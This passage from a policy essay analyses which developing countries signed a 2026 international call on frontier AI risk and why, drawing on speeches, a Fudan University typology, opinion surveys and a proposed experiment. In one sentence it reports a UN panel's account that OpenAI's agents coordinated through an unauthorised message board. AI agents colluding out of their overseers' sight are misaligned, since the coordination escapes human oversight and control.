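This is only partial evidence that the argument persuaded Barbados. A speech about a kill switch commits the country to much less than a law requiring one, and the summit also brought it attention and influence. Barbados was also not among the first signatories of the September call. Its weakness comes mainly from its size, which suggests that the argument may appeal more to small states than to poor ones. Nepal and the Maldives made related points at the Security Council in 2025, but Nepal has about 30 million people, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

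### India went the other way

India endorsed the warnings about frontier AI in 2023 and 2024 but was not among the first signatories of the 2026 call. The call was more demanding than the earlier texts because it raised the possibility of an international institution with a role in verification. India's absence probably does not mean it had concluded that AI was safe.

India's earlier statements suggest why it might dislike that idea. It told the Security Council in 2025 that access to AI for development must not be restricted. The national AI guidelines it published two months later include "innovation over restraint" among their principles and rely mainly on existing laws. India is also spending more than $1 billion on computing power and home-grown models. An international body to check OpenAI and DeepSeek could one day check Indian developers too, and India has distrusted such arrangements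 since the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In October, India's cybersecurity agency issued its alert about AI agents inside Indian computer systems. The alert came too late to affect the September decision, but it would have given the government a reason to reconsider.

### Incidents, warnings and European friends

Kenya's hospitals and payment systems were about as fragile in September 2026 as they had been a year earlier, so their fragility cannot explain why governments acted when they did. The obvious change was in the behaviour of AI systems, which the signatories themselves cite. Around the same time, the UN's scientific panel was describing the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, the panel said that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

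Warnings from the industry, which the call also cites, probably helped too. A president without his own AI experts may find it easier to ask for controls when the people selling the technology say it is moving too fast.

But leaders in Nigeria and Brazil heard the same news, so incidents and warnings explain when the call was made much better than they explain who signed it.

Ties to the sponsors better explain which countries signed at the launch. Eleven of the 20 are European, not counting Türkiye, and six are Nordic or Baltic. Moldova and Türkiye are candidates to join the European Union. Kenya and South Africa have trade agreements with it, and the leaders of Norway and Finland had both been Ramaphosa's guests in Johannesburg. These ties don't fully explain the list, because Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire also have trade agreements with the EU and neither signed at the launch.

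The hope of getting money or computing power explains these signatures less well. The call had no budget, and the poorest countries, which have the most to gain from help, did not sign it at first. The hope of funding more likely explains why so many governments sent people to the Geneva dialogue.

My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it ruled vulnerability out altogether.

 Leaders who already felt their countries were fragile may have taken the incidents more seriously, and a public list of signatures cannot reveal that.

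### Asking for help without accepting limits

The vulnerability argument is useful to a government that has no wish to restrain AI developers. It can bargain for capacity-building in three steps:

1. It says that it could not test a dangerous model or recover quickly from an attack.
2. It adds that its weakness endangers others, because an outbreak it fails to detect will spread and criminals can use its unprotected computers against targets abroad.
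3. It concludes that richer countries should help pay for its experts, laboratories and computing power.

All of this can be true without requiring a limit on frontier models. In the risk model's terms, the government is asking others to reduce its vulnerability but not to reduce the hazard itself. Kenya, for example, described such help as "shared security" in 2025. In the same debate, according to the UN transcript, Secretary-General Guterres named closing the gap in AI capacity as one of his four priorities and urged governments to support the funding options in his recent report. The Kenyan and Saudi event built on that report.

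A government may choose this course even if it believes that frontier AI is dangerous. Suppose a country would gain $30 million from a capacity-building fund. Slower AI development would save it $20 million in expected losses and cost it $10 million in delayed benefits, but it would get that net gain of $10 million whether or not it signed an agreement to limit development. Signing might also annoy an ally that pays for its clinics. Its best plan is to ask for the fund and leave the debate about limits to other countries, such as Norway.

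In climate talks, vulnerable countries have sought changes in big emitters' behaviour as well as money. Small island states asked for finance, but they also campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C and got that goal into the 2015 Paris Agreement. In the 2025 Security Council debate, Guatemala's proposal for red lines came closest to an equivalent, but Guatemala did not base it on its own vulnerability.

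Some officials who want their countries more involved in AI governance hardly use the catastrophe argument. A senior lawyer at Rwanda's justice ministry, writing in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, argued that poorer countries should join the debate now because AI already misjudges their people. One example was a lending system trained on Western habits that refuses a West African family a loan for a funeral. Another was the Kinyarwanda word *gukora*, which normally means "to work" but was a euphemism for killing during the 1994 genocide. The article is one person's opinion, not Rwandan policy, but its case for taking part would hold even if AI never caused a catastrophe.

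### Do the four Fudan types predict who signed?

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, sort countries in the Global South into four types by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. Their report came out two months before the call, so the call is a fair test of the typology, although Cai and Guan did not design the typology to predict signatures.

| Type | Main approach | Countries named | First signatories |
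|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Use AI for farming, health, schools and public services | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal | Kenya |
| Rule-balancing | Stay flexible through regional, non-binding rules | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Viet Nam | Singapore |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Build their own technology and shape the rules | Brazil, Egypt, India, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
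| External-embedding | Adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Cambodia, Costa Rica, Fiji, Uruguay | None |

Three of the eight sovereignty-shaping countries signed, but none of the four external-embedding countries did. The most natural prediction was the reverse, because external-embedding countries tend to adopt safety rules that others have written, while sovereignty-shaping countries should have been the most reluctant to sign.

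The typology fits African countries better. Cai and Guan say that development-first governments accept that AI has risks but resist narrowing the subject to frontier safety and expensive compliance. That is consistent with Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal and Rwanda not signing. Kenya, which signed, is the exception. Cai and Guan also thought the Global South was unlikely to act as a single bloc, and some of its countries signed while others did not.

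Capability may matter more than type. For most of these countries, Cai and Guan give a ranking of how ready the government is to use AI. Kenya, ranked 68th, signed, but none of the eight countries ranked below it did. A government may need some expertise to form a view on frontier models. If so, the weakness that makes a country vulnerable also makes it less likely to act. But only five countries in the table signed, so either pattern could easily be chance. Three other signatories from outside the rich West, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Moldova, are not in the table.

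### Hopeful publics and untested messages

Leaders in many developing countries would get little public credit for slowing AI down. In a 47-country survey that KPMG and the University of Melbourne published in 2025, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80% of Indonesians but 39% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

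Income does not explain all of the difference. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Brazilians and Americans were more worried than excited about AI, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. Many people had also given the subject little thought. Just 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI.

These surveys all came before the break-ins of summer 2026, which may have made people more worried. In developing countries, online surveys also tend to reach richer and better-educated people, who may be unusually keen on AI. Answers to a question about AI in general are weak evidence of whether someone would accept a delay to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

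Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether the vulnerability argument changes the minds of officials or the public in developing countries. Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments on existential risk in the United States and Britain, and studied a different question.

Researchers could run an experiment to test whether the argument persuades governments. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. A mayor's attendance made the town about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. That policy was cheap and benefited the town directly, so governments would be harder to persuade on frontier AI safety.

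In an experiment, researchers could randomly give each official one of three messages: that AI threatens everyone, that it threatens their own country most, or that their country lacks access to it. They would then ask whether the official would support mandatory testing if it delayed a useful health tool by six months. To reliably detect a rise in support from 30% to 40%, they would need about 350 officials for each message, or about 1,050 in total, which is roughly eight from each developing country in the UN.
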